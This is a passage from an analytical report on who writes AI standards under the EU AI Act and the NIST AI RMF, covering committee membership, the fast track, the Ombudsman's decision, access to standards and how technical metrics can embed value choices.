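If standards are not ready, Article 41 allows the Commission to write *common specifications*, technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It can do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss a deadline and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable period. Common specifications are harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it withdraws the specifications.

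The standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the risk management standard, but its planned publication in March 2027 gives the Commission a reason to wait before writing common specifications. Waiting is reasonable only up to a point, because the specifications take time to write and companies need time to adopt them. If most companies need 12 months, specifications published after December 2026 will come too late for them to be ready when the duties begin.

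## Who writes the standards and who is heard

A provider that follows a cited standard gains legal protection, even though no legislature wrote the standard. Three bodies write most of the documents in this field, and they differ in who pays, who decides and who may read the result.

| | SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | JTC 21 (CEN and CENELEC) | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Mostly experts from national standards bodies | Mostly experts from national standards bodies | NIST staff |
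| Who decides | National standards bodies, by vote | National standards bodies, by vote | NIST, which answers to the US government |
| Who pays | Experts' employers, membership fees and sales of standards | The same, plus some EU grants | US taxpayers |
| Who can read a draft | Participants, until the ballot | Participants, until the public enquiry | Everyone, once NIST asks for comments |
| Who can read the final text | Buyers | Buyers, and people who request a cited standard from the Commission | Everyone, free of charge |

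### How the committees work

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, produced both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of the committee's working groups. These posts matter because the leader of a working group decides when its members have reached consensus.

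Attending standards meetings is expensive. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which keeps trade unions and other outsiders informed, had to report on SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney from the meeting's documents because none of its contributors could go.

JTC 21 has five working groups. The leader of the one that drafts prEN 18228 comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Each country's standards body works out its position in a *mirror committee* of national members and then votes in JTC 21. Small Business Standards and three other organisations, which represent consumers, workers and the environment, have a right under EU law to take part but cannot vote. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers, also without a vote.

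A German carers' organisation that wanted prEN 18228 to mention employment gaps could join DIN, the German standards body, pay the membership fee, and send someone to meetings for several years. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. The organisation could also wait for the public enquiry and send a comment, which is probably all a small charity could manage.

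EU grants cover part of the cost for the four recognised organisations. The Commission pays them an average of about €4.2 million a year in total, with individual amounts ranging from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. That money has to cover standards of every kind, of which AI is a small part.

NIST drafts its guidance itself and then asks the public for comments. For the first version of the AI RMF, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. A carers' organisation could have taken part by sending an email, but it could not have blocked a text it disliked, because nobody outside NIST had a vote.

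### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described as members, either by themselves or by others. It found 143.

| Affiliation | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
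| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, usually one from each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission says JTC 21 has more than 200 registered experts. If the total were exactly 200, the count would be missing 57 people, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. Consultants may well be more likely than civil servants to declare their membership online, because advertising on LinkedIn can bring them clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to expect a bias in who declares membership.

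The European Commission has made conflicting statements about whether industry holds a majority among the experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still the majority. A year later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, about a survey launched in March 2025. The survey had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because a freelance consultant could count as independent in one and as industry in the other. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

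Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. An expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. These accounts are anonymous and hard to verify, partly because the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

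The content of the standards is better evidence of who prevailed than committee membership is. An expert active in both committees said that large technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the European standard on quality management, which would have brought in ISO's organisational definition of risk. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and JTC 21 then based EN 18286 on harm to people instead. The companies with the most representatives therefore lost on the definition of risk, the point that matters most to a rejected applicant. The Commission had also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so a public authority probably helped to decide the outcome.

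### The fast track

In October 2025, with the standards already late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could go straight to publication if the national bodies approved it in the public enquiry.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of JTC 21 objected to the measures, warning that they could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The accelerated drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, among the subjects where value judgements are hardest to avoid. Limiting the drafting group to active experts also favours organisations that can afford to participate actively.

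The standards bodies replied that the measures were temporary and the process remained open. CEN-CENELEC point out that the working groups still see each draft before it goes to enquiry, where everyone can comment on it. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 also prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

The defence is more persuasive about the vote than about the comments. National bodies also vote during the enquiry, so they can still reject a bad draft. But if they approve it and skip the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments only in the next version of the standard. Suppose the carers' organisation pointed out during the enquiry that a draft on bias let providers report one error rate for all applicants. CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft with that flaw, and after citation it would protect providers who reported only the overall rate. The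 organisation's comment could then change only the next version, which would be too late to help the first applicants.

The fast track was supposed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but the logging standard is not due until May 2027. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, so that the public could see members' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

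The Commission rejected this. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, depriving the committee of much of the technical knowledge it needs. This is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but not against making them disclose it, since a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, but publishing a list of affiliations would have little or no effect on sales of standards.

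The Commission also changed its account of its own role during the inquiry. In January 2025 it wrote that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for "the way in which they produce it". After the Ombudsman reminded it that the EU's Court of Justice expects "detailed monitoring", it accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It also described a February 2025 review in which about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

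The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, in which Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

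Both sides can find support in this decision, but its effect is limited. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private associations, so she cleared the Commission without ruling on whether JTC 21 has a fair balance of members. The Commission is also free to ignore her suggestions.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies sell their texts. This is normal for a standard on screw threads but harder to justify when the text has legal effects, because people then have to pay to learn what the law requires.

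In March 2024 the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore requires the Commission to disclose them on request. Two non-profit organisations had brought the case after the Commission refused them copies of toy safety standards.

The Commission accepts the ruling but reads it narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access starts then. For the documents a screening provider might use, this has the following results:

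| Document | Can anyone obtain it from the Commission under the ruling? |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Yes, since its citation on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Not until the Commission cites the final version |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | No, because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act |
| Minutes and working papers of JTC 21 | No, according to the Commission |

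The Commission argues that it must refuse access to working papers because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The law on this point is unsettled. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

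The narrow reading is enough for a provider that only wants to comply with a standard in force, but not for one that needs a year to prepare, or for a carers' organisation that wants to know why the committee rejected its comment.

Standards bodies that gave free access to their standards would have to replace the income from sales. Higher membership fees would make it even harder for small organisations to take part and worsen the imbalance that critics complain about. Public funding would avoid that problem but give governments more influence over the standards bodies.

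### When a government edits the text

In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. It did so in the AI Action Plan, which is a policy document rather than an executive order. NIST says that a revised version is "in progress", and the 2023 text remains on its website.

How much will change is uncertain. The 2023 version lists fairness, including the management of harmful biases, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and names the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. NIST could delete every mention of diversity and still tell organisations to test for harmful bias, or it could interpret the instruction broadly and remove most of the material on fairness. A screening provider that relied on the second kind of revision would have less reason to check which people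 tend to have gaps in employment.

At the end of May 2026, NIST also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said the group would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", in line with the Action Plan (The National, 2026). But the consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation, so the new name is weak evidence that NIST is doing less testing. Since autumn 2026, NIST has used "super intelligence (SI)" in place of "AI" because, according to its *Super intelligence*, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed it to use that term.

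Public consultations continue alongside these instructions. For example, a draft report on attacks against AI systems is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). Commenters can improve the technical content, but they cannot overrule the White House on which harms the AI RMF should mention. In Europe, no single government could order such a deletion, because the national bodies vote on the text and the Commission can only refuse to cite it.

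### Values and test methods

Critics of the European system argue that some decisions, such as how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, are political and do not belong in a technical committee. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes barring standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. It also calls for EU laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion.

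*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that legislators may delegate to experts, as they do with central banks, but objects to how standards bodies work and who takes part in them. Legislators give a central bank a goal, such as stable prices, and anyone can see from the inflation figures whether it is succeeding. The AI Act gives standards bodies no comparable measure of acceptable risk, and nobody publishes figures on, for example, how many job applicants unfairly lose an interview.

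The case for committees is that legislators cannot write test methods. Even Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who doubts that private organisations should make decisions about rights, told Corporate Europe Observatory that laws would become still more complex if they had to contain all the technical details. Such laws would also go out of date quickly.

These arguments concern different decisions, as the screening tool illustrates.

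| Decision | What depends on it | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a penalty for employment gaps is unlawful discrimination | Whether the provider may keep any such penalty | Legislators and courts |
| The highest error rate allowed | At 12% instead of 8%, 256 more wrongful rejections a year | Legislators, or an authority that answers to them |
| Whose errors to measure | Whether the original tool's error rate appears as 6% or 15% | A committee that includes affected groups |
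| How to calculate the upper bound | Whether a small test can pass a bad tool by luck | A technical committee |

The third row is difficult because a choice of metric can affect people's rights while looking technical. A committee that chose the error rate for all qualified applicants would have hidden the harm to carers without discussing their rights. A ban on defining values in standards would not cover this choice, because the standard would contain only a formula. People who know the affected groups need to see the formula while the committee can still change it. That need is a stronger reason for openness than the right to read the finished standard.

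On the second row, JTC 21's draft leaves the limit to each provider, which both sides tend to overlook. Legislators left the choice to a committee, and the committee left it to the company that sells the tool, which is even less accountable to applicants. A more balanced JTC 21 would not change that unless its members were willing to write a limit into the standard, and they have little democratic authority to do so.

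Legislators could not set an error rate for every AI system, but for a use as common as recruitment they could set a baseline, such as requiring that a tool treat no group worse than careful human recruiters do. The committee would then work out how to measure this. The American experience shows that elected governments can also weaken protections, but a limit in a statute would be harder to weaken than one in guidance that the executive can rewrite without a vote.
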